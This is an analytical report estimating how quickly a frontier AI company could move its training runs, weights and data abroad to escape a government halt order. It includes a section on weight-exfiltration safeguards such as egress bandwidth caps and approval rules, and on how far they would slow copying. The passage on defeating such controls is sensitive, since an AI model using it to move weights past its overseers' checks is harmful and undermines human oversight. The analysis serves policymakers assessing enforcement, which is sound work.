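# How quickly a frontier AI project could relocate training to another country

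## What would have to move, and what counts as relocation

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make them, and most of the computing they use is in the United States. Training one model occupies a very large number of specialized chips for weeks or months, so a government has something physical to act on. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes Axios reporting.

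One objection to any order of that kind is that the work would continue in another country. The strength of this objection depends largely on how long the move would take. A government has many chances to react during a year-long move but may have none if the move takes a week.

### Why the question arises

People often confuse two worries. The more familiar one is that if American companies stop, Chinese ones will not. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on roughly these grounds in September 2026, although leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had backed a coordinated one. The law professor Gilad Abiri calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that it fails at its own goal because a lead gained by giving up oversight does not last, noting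 that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

Relocation, in which the same company continues abroad with the same staff and half-trained model, is a separate worry that Abiri's argument does not settle. In *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, Stein-Perlman (2023) identified two particularly important questions: whether a US lab could "effectively move" to escape regulation, and how far the United States could apply its rules beyond its borders. Stein-Perlman asked anyone who knew the answers to share them. Lukas Gloor replied in a comment that a lab would have to find computing capacity wherever it went.

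On May 24, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the rules in the European Union's draft AI Act that "if we can't comply with them, we will cease operations". Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). The EU adopted the Act the following year, and OpenAI stayed. The threat was to stop offering a service in Europe, and no training run depended on it.

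OpenAI gave a similar warning in California. Its letter of August 21, 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) opposed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of frontier models, and predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, so the prediction was not tested. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's conversion to a for-profit structure. SFist's *OpenAI rumored to be considering move out of California* (2025) relayed the description of this as a "last-ditch" option, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that a spokesperson said there were no concrete plans. Seven weeks later the company and the state agreed on the restructuring, as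 the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records.

In early 2026, the talk of relocating came from outside Anthropic. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, London's mayor invited it to move to the city, as City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* reported. Amodei promised to fight the government in US courts.

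The companies stayed each time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the disputes were about product rules, liability, corporate form and government contracts. No government told a developer to stop training. A company under such an order would have far more to gain from moving, and it would need to move something much more specific than a headquarters.

### How a frontier model is made

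A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, software feeds the model a huge amount of text and other data in small pieces, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece. For every weight, the software then calculates whether raising or lowering it would have made the actual next piece more likely, and adjusts it slightly in that direction. A full run repeats this step a great many times.

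The size of each shift depends on the history of the run. In Adam, a widely used method, the update to a weight *w* is roughly

*w* ← *w* − η · *m* / √*v*

where η sets the step size, *m* is a running average of recent slopes (how steeply the error rises as *w* rises) and *v* is a running average of those slopes squared. The software keeps an *m* and a *v* for every weight, plus counters that track how far the run has got. Together with the weights, these make up the training state. Someone who holds only the weights can use the model or train it further, but cannot resume the interrupted run exactly.

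No single chip could train a frontier model in a human lifetime, so developers divide the work among a cluster of many chips wired together. The chips exchange results at almost every step, and one slow link or broken chip can hold up all the others. Because breakdowns are common at this scale, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the training state at one moment, and restart from the latest one after a failure. In principle, they can also restart from a checkpoint on a different cluster in another country, losing only the work done since the last save.

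Pretraining produces a model that continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Post-training then shapes its skills and behavior, partly by having it imitate worked examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights towards what scored well. Because post-training starts from a checkpoint that pretraining produces, a developer can do the two stages in different places.

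Before committing a large cluster to the main run for months, researchers train many small models to compare data mixtures, designs and settings. During the run, they test intermediate checkpoints, investigate sudden jumps in the error, and prepare the next model. This work takes a large share of a developer's computing and probably most of its researchers' attention. A company that moved only its main run could finish the current model but would struggle to start a better one.

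### What a project depends on

Some of what a project needs is in files that are easy to copy abroad while keeping the originals. These are the weights, checkpoints, training data, RL tasks and graders, and records of past experiments. Once a copy exists abroad, seizing or deleting the originals does not undo the transfer.

Software copies just as easily, but engineers write much of it for particular chips and networks. Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", which assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several cloud providers. The company told investors in its stock market prospectus that this took years of heavy investment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer with software like this can choose among more foreign clusters than one whose code runs well on only one kind of chip.

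To relocate training, a developer must either ship its chips or find others abroad, and the destination must already have the power to run them. In the same prospectus, Anthropic wrote that training "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Compute was its largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Other companies own most of the hardware. Forlini lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the main suppliers, along with deals for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX through 2029. Even under Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to set up its own data centers, partners will secure the sites and power and Anthropic will lease the computing. Anthropic therefore could not ship these chips abroad on its own and would need either its suppliers' help or new suppliers.

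People can move, or work remotely where the law allows it, and they have knowledge that nobody has written down. Some already need a government's permission to stay in the country where they work. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that US authorities approved 219 Anthropic beneficiaries for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreigners temporarily, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The company has warned investors of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Such actions can force staff to leave the country, but they would do little to stop staff from leaving by choice.

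A company can move money abroad quickly, but it would still be bound by its existing commitments. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Forlini puts its commitments for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. The estimates may differ because they include different commitments. Adding the SpaceX deals and $125.2 billion of Anthropic Direct leases to Forlini's total gives about $790 billion to $810 billion. On either estimate, Anthropic has committed to spend several times the cash it holds. It can pay only if revenue, which was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, keeps growing, so it would have to keep serving customers throughout a move.

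Legal permission is the only item that a company must obtain again rather than copy or move. It often needs permission from two governments, because the home country may control what leaves and the host country decides what may operate. Export controls can apply to a model itself. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that the US government imposed them on one of Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026.

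### Three grades of relocation

How many of these things have to move depends on what the company is trying to keep going. Relocation comes in three grades.

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | One run, or one stage of training | The project's training as a whole, experiments included | The company, for good |
| Where training runs | A foreign data center the developer already uses | Rented or partner capacity abroad | Capacity that does not depend on the home country |
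| What stays at home | Nearly everything else | Headquarters, owners, many staff and customers | Nothing the company needs |
| Hardest thing to find | Free time on the foreign cluster | Enough chips and power, quickly | New suppliers, investors and a legal home |

In grade 1, the developer has already solved most of the problem through ordinary business, because it has a contract, its software runs at the site, and somebody there knows the machines. The number of such sites depends partly on policy. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported that in November 2026 President Trump was looking to ban US firms from building AI data centers in foreign countries. A ban on new building would leave a developer fewer foreign sites to move to later.

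Grades 1 and 2 both leave the company within its home government's reach. Its executives, bank accounts and main customers are still there, so an order can bind the company wherever its chips are. Only grade 3 is an attempt to escape that reach, and it is by far the most demanding. In the March 2026 essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht describes frontier developers as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute" and argues that US computing and capital markets tie them to the country. Anthropic alone had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online, against roughly 57,000 AI chips in all of the EU's public supercomputers. That comparison leaves out private data centers in Europe and everything in the Gulf and Asia. It is strong evidence against a European government being able to host the whole company, but much weaker evidence against a company renting whatever capacity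 it could find.

Leicht would prefer a gradual shift that places a "sizeable minority" of American developers' computing and business in allied democracies, for resilience against political changes in Washington. But every foreign cluster that a developer brings into normal use makes a later grade 1 move easier, whatever the reason for building it.

### Relocation time, response time and margin

Relocation time is the time from the decision to move until useful training is under way abroad. What counts as useful depends on the grade. Grade 1 requires only that the interrupted run, or the chosen stage, proceeds stably at roughly normal speed. Grade 2 also requires working experiments, and grade 3 requires that the company can keep training without its former country's suppliers.

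Response time runs from the start of the move until a government order against it takes effect. It consists of the time the government takes to notice the move and decide what to do, plus the time whoever receives the order takes to comply. Often the government will already have ordered a halt at home. In that case, response time ends when a further order, or enforcement of the first one, stops the work abroad.

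Margin = relocation time − (noticing + deciding + compliance)

A positive margin means that the government acts before training resumes. Suppose a company needs 40 days to find a foreign cluster and another 20 for bring-up, the work between getting access to a cluster and training on it stably at normal speed. Copying the files takes 5 days and moving key staff takes 30, but both can happen during the search, so relocation time is 60 days. If the government needs 25 days to notice, 14 to decide and 7 to secure compliance, response time is 46 days and the margin is 14 days.

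These figures are invented, but they illustrate a difference between the two sides. The company can do several things at once, so its slowest chain of tasks determines how long the move takes, and faster copying would not shorten it in this example. The government's steps mostly follow one another, so saving a day on any of them shortens its total by a day. The subtraction assumes that the move starts on the day of the decision. If the company first spends ten days planning without doing anything an outsider could notice, the government really has 4 days to spare.

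If the company already trains on a suitable foreign cluster and can clear space on it at once, relocation time falls to 10 days, with 5 for copying and 5 for restarting. The margin falls to minus 36 days, so the company trains abroad for about five weeks before the order takes effect. If the run had 90 days left, it would still lose the last 54 to the order.

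## Copying weights, checkpoints and training data abroad

Copying is usually the quickest part of a relocation. Its length depends on the size of the files, the speed of the link and the share of that speed that the transfer achieves. File sizes are in bytes, link speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is 8 bits, so:

time in seconds = 8 × bytes / (bits per second × share of the link achieved)

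A share of 1 means that the transfer fills the link, and halving the share doubles the transfer time. Real transfers use less than the full link because other traffic shares it, the storage at one end cannot keep up, or the sender has to wait for confirmations from a distant receiver. Engineers avoid most of that waiting by running many transfers in parallel, which reduces the effect of distance.

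### How large the files are

A model's size in bytes is its number of weights, also called parameters, times the bytes per weight. Developers commonly store a finished model at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter.

The training state is about seven times the size of the 16-bit weights alone. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter for a standard setup. The chips do much of their arithmetic with a 16-bit copy of the weights, which takes 2 bytes per parameter. The Adam optimizer, which adjusts the weights, keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy (4 bytes), because the smallest numbers would be lost in 16 bits. It also keeps two running averages (4 bytes each).

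Other work supports this figure. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts a full checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) measured the checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters at 1,863 GiB, or about 2 TB (a terabyte, TB, is a trillion bytes), which is 12 bytes per parameter. The software saves the weights only in 32-bit form, since it can recreate the 16-bit copy by rounding them. Counters and other records added almost nothing to the checkpoint's size.

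Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one running average for most weights instead of two, which cuts the total from 14 bytes per weight to about 10. Compression can also shrink the files. *BitSnap* (2025) reports compressing the 16-bit weights by a factor of 16 and the optimizer's numbers by a factor of 2, which would reduce the original 14 bytes to about 6.

It is less clear whether a developer could leave the running averages behind. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats them as essential for restarting a run, while *LLMTailor* warns of large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes without them. *LLMTailor*'s milder description seems more accurate, because the averages mostly reflect recent steps and the software can build new ones, though the restart would be rough. On a fast link, leaving them out would save only minutes, so a developer would have little reason to try.

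### How long the copy takes

Our example model has one trillion parameters. Its weights take up 2 TB and its full training state takes up 14 TB. This size is realistic, since Anthropic wrote of "multi-terabyte model weights" in its February 2026 risk report. The table shows how long it would take to copy the model and two collections of training data if each transfer used the link's full capacity. A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes.

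| | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Training state | 14 TB | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| Text data | 120 TB | 11 days | 27 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Images, audio and video | 10 PB | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9.3 days |

Sending the 14-terabyte training state at 100 gigabits per second would take 8 × 14 trillion / 100 billion = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. At half that speed, it would take 37 minutes. A model five times larger would take about an hour and a half at full speed. Uncertainty about the size of frontier models, which developers rarely publish, therefore changes the transfer time by hours at most.

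These speeds are ordinary for large cloud customers. The main cloud companies sell dedicated links at 10 and 100 gigabits per second, and some sell links at 400. Submarine cables carry far more. Dunant, a Google cable between Virginia and France that opened in 2021, has a design capacity of about 250 terabits per second, so a transfer at 100 gigabits per second would use about 0.04% of it.

The tighter limits are at the two ends of the connection. A hard drive writes perhaps 250 megabytes per second, so the receiving site needs about 50 of them working in parallel to keep up with a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Any large AI data center has storage on that scale. But a developer that has just signed with a new provider may not yet have a dedicated link, and installing one can take weeks. Until then, it would have to use the site's existing connection.

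The run does not have to stop while the copy is under way. Han and colleagues describe how training systems routinely send checkpoints to separate storage, such as Amazon's S3 service, in case many machines fail together. A developer can copy from that storage while the chips keep working. If it sends the bulky material first, only the final checkpoint has to cross after the run stops at home. (Sending updates back and forth throughout a run is a different and much harder problem.)

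### Training data

Training text is much bulkier than the model trained on it. Language models process text as tokens, which average about four characters in English, and each character usually takes one byte. A collection of 30 trillion tokens is therefore about 120 TB, which takes under 3 hours to copy at 100 gigabits per second.

Pictures and video lengthen the transfer from hours to days. The table's illustrative 10 PB would take a little over 9 days at 100 gigabits per second. Much of that time need not delay the restart, because a run reads its data gradually. If a 90-day run reads all 10 PB once, it needs about 111 TB a day, which a link running at just over 10 gigabits per second could supply during training. A run that is two-thirds finished may need only the remaining third of the data. A developer preparing its next model abroad would eventually want the whole collection, but could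 wait longer for it.

A project could also ship the data on storage devices instead of sending it over a link. Some versions of Amazon's Snowball, a rugged box built for this purpose, have held 210 TB. One of these could hold both the training state and the text, and 48 could hold 10 PB. If all 48 arrived in a day, the shipment would match a link of about 930 gigabits per second, not counting the time to fill and empty the boxes.

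Huang and Lin's Wall Street Journal report *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025) describes a case on a smaller scale. In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives, which held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model at a Malaysian data center. By mid-June the engineers had returned with several hundred gigabytes, including the new model's parameters. Malaysia was still verifying such reports a week after the story appeared, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

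Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* applies the 80 TB figure to each drive, which would make 4.8 PB in all. The Journal's wording suggests a total of 80 TB, which is much more plausible because the largest hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 TB.

The engineers chose to fly because they expected an internet transfer to take months. If 80 TB takes two months, the connection averages only about 120 megabits per second. At 100 gigabits per second, the same data would transfer in under two hours. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer with a poor connection can still move its data quickly, but weak evidence of how long a large American company with dedicated links would take.

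Preparation took far longer than the journey. The company's engineers spent more than eight weeks optimizing the data and adjusting the training program before they left, because they knew major changes would be difficult afterwards. About five months passed between the start of that work and the return with a model. A developer whose staff can reach both sites over a network can correct mistakes after the move, so it has less need to get everything right beforehand.

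### What takes longer than the transfer

The formula doesn't include the time needed to gather the right files. At a large developer, raw data, filtered data and data ready for training may sit in different storage systems and even with different cloud companies. Engineers have to establish which version of the data the training run uses and how far through that data it has got. Billions of small files also take longer to copy than the same amount of data in a few large files, because each file adds overhead.

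In the systems that Han and colleagues describe, each chip saves its own part of the training state, so a copied checkpoint is complete only when every part from the same training step has arrived. The cluster abroad may also have a different number of chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a checkpoint format that lets a later run divide the saved numbers among its chips differently, and names two other tools built for the same purpose. A developer whose software lacks this feature would have to convert the checkpoint first.

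RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks, are harder to copy than text because they are working programs. A coding task may need a particular operating system, software packages and a server that runs the tests. Another may need a second model to grade the answers. If one of these is missing, the environment may fail outright or, worse, give wrong scores that nobody notices for a while.

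Some training data comes from outside firms. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) names Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor among the companies that build specialized data for AI developers, including simulated workplaces. A contract may restrict which company can use the data or where, so legal work could take weeks even if the files could be copied abroad in an hour. The same can be true of licensed books, news archives and video.

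The developer's code is tiny by comparison, but it relies on internal services that assign jobs to chips, fetch software and record results. It also relies on secrets, which are the passwords and cryptographic keys that programs use to access and decrypt data and to prove their identity to one another. Engineers normally issue new secrets for a new site, and often discover that one is missing only when a program fails.

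No published account gives the time a frontier developer needs to copy its weights, checkpoints and training data abroad. At a foreign site that already trains the developer's models, most of this work is already done, and a day or two seems a reasonable guess for the rest. With a new provider, one to several weeks seems more likely. The work can begin before the new chips are available, so it might not delay the restart even if it takes several weeks.

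### Limits on outgoing data

Developers have their own reasons to make weights hard to copy, including that anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, which included limits on the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that these limits, called egress bandwidth controls, take advantage of the large size of the weights. A thief would have to send out an unusual amount of data, which security systems could spot and block. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and aimed eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would have great difficulty removing the weights before anyone noticed.

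*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the reasoning for a stricter version, which caps the total amount of data that leaves a data center. If only 10 GB leave, nobody can have taken more than that, whatever method they used. But customers' answers also have to leave, and a data center that wrote a trillion tokens a day would send out about 4 TB of plain text, twice the size of the weights in the example above. The paper proposes compressing the text heavily. Weights are generally harder to compress, so a lower cap would hamper a thief more than a customer.

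Anthropic has not published its limits, but the formula shows what different ones would do:

| Cap on outgoing data | 2 TB of weights | 14 TB of training state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 13 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 130 days |
| 10 gigabytes per day | 200 days | 3.8 years |

With a cap of 100 megabits per second, copying would take a thousand times as long as over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. That could greatly hinder a thief but would matter much less to the developer, which sets the cap and can raise it. Such a cap would slow a relocation only if someone else, such as the cloud company or a regulator, controlled it.

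Anthropic explained in the report accompanying its ASL-3 rules that an employee who wants access to weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission expires automatically. The February 2026 risk report also describes technical blocks on writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. These measures stop one dishonest employee from sending the weights abroad alone. If the company's leadership had decided on the move, the approvals might take only hours.

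Meeting security standards at the destination could take longer. The ASL-3 report requires outside companies that host Anthropic's models to have equivalent protections, including audit logs, penetration testing and defenses against insiders. A provider that already hosts the models should already meet these conditions. A new provider might need weeks or months, unless Anthropic relaxed its rules.

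The limits may also not apply in every case. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that bandwidth limits were still among the ten controls the company listed that summer. Anthropic had redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

### Weights that are already abroad

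Developers have already copied the weights of some released models abroad. The chips that answer a customer's request must hold the model's weights in their combined memory, so a developer that offers to process requests inside a foreign region has to keep a copy of the weights there.

OpenAI runs models on chips in at least two places abroad, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. It added processing in Europe for some business customers in January 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). The help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* now lists the Emirates as well. Some steps, such as routing a request or extracting text from a document, may still happen elsewhere, but the processing that needs the weights stays in the region. The page lists only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna as available in the Emirates, so a region with one OpenAI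 model does not necessarily have them all.

By default, Anthropic's own service may run requests "in any available geography", according to the company's *Data residency*, and customers who want processing only in the United States pay 10 percent more for recent models. The surcharge suggests that some requests normally run abroad, though the page does not list the countries. Google Cloud offers Claude, Anthropic's model, through a European option that can shift requests between several of its regions within the EU. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* also advertises processing within particular regions.

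A copy of this kind is a finished model. It may be in a compressed format that suits answering questions better than further training, and the developer's unreleased models may not be there. A company with suitable chips nearby could use the copy as the starting point for more post-training, if the law allowed it. To resume an interrupted pretraining run, the company would still need the latest checkpoint from home.

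## How much computing is needed, and how much is free abroad

A developer that has copied its files abroad still needs chips to run them on. Finishing one model takes tens of thousands of chips for a few months, and the world outside the United States and China has many times that number. Moving a whole research program could take most of those chips. In both cases, the main difficulty is that the chips are already in use.

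### What one training run needs

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

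An H100 chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A real run gets less out of it, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40 percent of the peak, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster, the run needs

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 253 billion chip-seconds

This is about 2.9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s.

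Meta published both the amount of computing and the chip time used to train Llama 3.1, which allows a check on this method. The largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30.8 million H100-hours, or 1.3 million chip-days. The formula gives 1.1 million chip-days, which is a little low but close enough for this purpose.

The number format matters more, because an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A run that did all its arithmetic in 8 bits at the same efficiency would need only about 16,000 chips. Newer chips are also faster. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit speeds. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so roughly 14,000 of them would match 32,500 H100s on paper.

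The table applies the 16-bit calculation to runs of different sizes.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Example | Chip-days | H100-equivalents for 90 days | For 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | Threshold Anthropic proposes for regulation | 290,000 | 3,300 | 1,600 |
| 10²⁶ | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 2.9 million | 32,500 | 16,000 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | A possible size for Claude Fable 5.0 | 8.8 million | 98,000 | 49,000 |
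| 1.5 × 10²⁷ | A guess at Anthropic's next large model | 44 million | 490,000 | 240,000 |

The last two sizes come from Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. Nesov was guessing at the sizes, and had recently lowered the estimate for the next model from 6 × 10²⁷. But Nesov is right about the wording, and this matters because a government would worry most about the largest run. Using 10²⁶ as the requirement could understate the computing needed by a factor of ten or more.

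Other developers may also need more computing than Anthropic to train an equally capable model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. He also said Anthropic has recommended the 10²⁵ threshold since June 2026 because a 10²⁶ threshold could miss some capable models.

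Efficiency gains, however, reduce the computing needed to match a given model. Nesov supposes that training methods new in 2026 need about a third as much computing as earlier methods for the same result. If so, a developer could match a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that only wanted to reproduce its current best model abroad would then need fewer chips each year, although staying at the frontier would still require more.

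A relocated run could use fewer than the full 32,500 chips, but it would take longer. The 14-terabyte training state of the trillion-parameter model in the last section would fit in the combined memory of about 175 H100s, although a working run also needs space for intermediate results. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would last almost ten months, which would give a government plenty of time to interrupt it. If the run was two-thirds finished when it moved, these chips could complete it in a little over three months.

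### What a whole project needs

A frontier developer uses far more computing than its main training run takes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity the company disclosed. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 2 percent of OpenAI's chips. OpenAI uses the rest to answer customers' requests, run experiments, train other models and generate attempts at reinforcement learning tasks.

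A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would also cost little compared with what Anthropic spends on computing. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, a data center in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbor, Colossus 2. Dividing the whole payment by the capacity of Colossus 1 alone gives $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, so the real price must be lower. Even at $5.70, the run would cost about $400 million. That is about 4 percent of the company's bill for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, which *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts at almost $10 billion.

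If a government stopped training but not the sale of AI services, a company could move its training program abroad and keep serving customers from home. If a third of OpenAI's chips did research and training at the end of 2025 (an invented share), the company would have needed about 570,000 H100-equivalents abroad to move that work, more than 17 times as many as for the single run.

Experiments are easier to place than the main run, though, because each small model trains separately and a developer can spread hundreds of them over several modest clusters. So a grade 2 relocation, which moves all of the training, needs many more chips in total but only one large block of them.

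### How much exists outside the United States and China

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The estimates rest mainly on customs records, which are unusually informative for AI chips because almost all advanced ones pass through packaging plants in Taiwan (何, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 2026).

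China is an unlikely destination for an American developer for legal and political reasons, and much of its hardware would also be a poor fit. It has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing capacity, because many of its chips are less powerful. Software written for Nvidia, Google or Amazon chips would also need a lot of work to run well on Huawei's.

To convert the remaining 18 percent into a number of chips, we need the total running worldwide, which nobody knows precisely. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to reach a data center and start working. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if the delay was three months, and 12 million if it was six.

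| World total | Basis | 18 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Running at the end of 2025, six-month delay | 2.2 million |
| 15 million | Round figure within Epoch AI's range | 2.7 million |
| 16 million | Running at the end of 2025, three-month delay | 2.9 million |
| 20 million | Sold by the end of 2025 | 3.6 million |

The estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 is a fair central one, but the true number could easily be a third higher or lower. Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales mostly span a factor of about two. The 18 percent share outside the United States is an average over several years. 何 reports that the American share of new capacity was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, so the share elsewhere may have been somewhat above 18 percent when the year began.

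Smuggling, on the other hand, could make the 2.7 million figure too high, because customs records may place a chip in Malaysia when it is really in China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the import data missed all of them, the 2.7 million would fall to 2 million at the median and 1.1 million at the top of the range. This correction is probably too large, because the 10 percent seems to include most of the smuggled chips already. The median is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of China's total, which makes that total about 2 million, the same as 10 percent of the 20 million chips sold.

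Even 1.1 million would be more than 30 times the 32,500 needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 equaled 63 percent of the central estimate, so a developer of that size could not have moved everything abroad without displacing most of the computing in dozens of countries.

Both sides of this comparison have grown since then. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that some 60 very large sites, running or under construction in July 2026, had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing. This implies a world total of about 44 million, 18 percent of which is 8 million. OpenAI's capacity was on course to quadruple during 2026, to almost 7 million. It has therefore become easier to place a single training run abroad, but not all the computing of a company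 OpenAI's size.

### Why so little of it is free

AI chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive, so data center owners try to find customers before the chips are installed. CoreWeave, an American company that specializes in renting out AI chips, told investors in 2025 that 96 percent of its revenue in the previous year had come from committed contracts, which typically ran for two to five years. Customers on such contracts pay whether or not they use the chips.

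Rental prices indicate how much computing is left over, because owners with many idle chips would cut prices to rent them out. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the tight supply. Supply has since grown quickly. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But most buyers at this scale order well in advance, so a latecomer may be unable to rent any of this record shipment.

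Some spare capacity always exists, because contracts end and customers overestimate their needs. If 2 percent of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents were free, that would be 54,000, more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But they would be in small groups at many sites, and one training run needs most of its chips in one place. Short-term rentals are much smaller. When Amazon began selling fixed-term reservations of AI chips in 2023, one reservation could cover at most 512 chips for 14 days, though Amazon later allowed longer ones. A developer would need more than 60 512-chip reservations, in the same place and at the same time, to reach 32,500 chips.

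By Liang's figures, the 60 or so largest sites average 200,000 H100-equivalents each, and any finished one could hold the run several times over. But most of these are in the United States, and the other 73 percent of the world's capacity is in smaller data centers. So the number of single sites with 32,500 H100-equivalents outside the United States and China is much smaller than one would expect from the total of 2.7 million. A count of these sites would be more useful to governments than any national total, because a large run could restart at them. No public list covers them all.

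Even a large site may be unsuitable for training if the connections between its groups of chips are too slow. In training, all the groups have to keep exchanging results, whereas they can answer customers' requests without communicating with one another. An owner who expects only to serve customers can therefore save money by installing slower connections, and upgrading them later means buying and fitting thousands of cables and switches. H100-equivalents do not reflect connection speed, because they measure only the arithmetic each chip can do.

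A developer can also free chips abroad for training by moving the customer requests they handle to chips in the United States. This would be possible if an order stopped training in the United States but still allowed the company to serve customers from there, because the chips that had been training would be available. Customers who pay for processing in their own region would limit this, as would slow connections at the foreign site. Still, a government that counted only vacant chips abroad would underestimate what the company could use.

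### Who owns the chips

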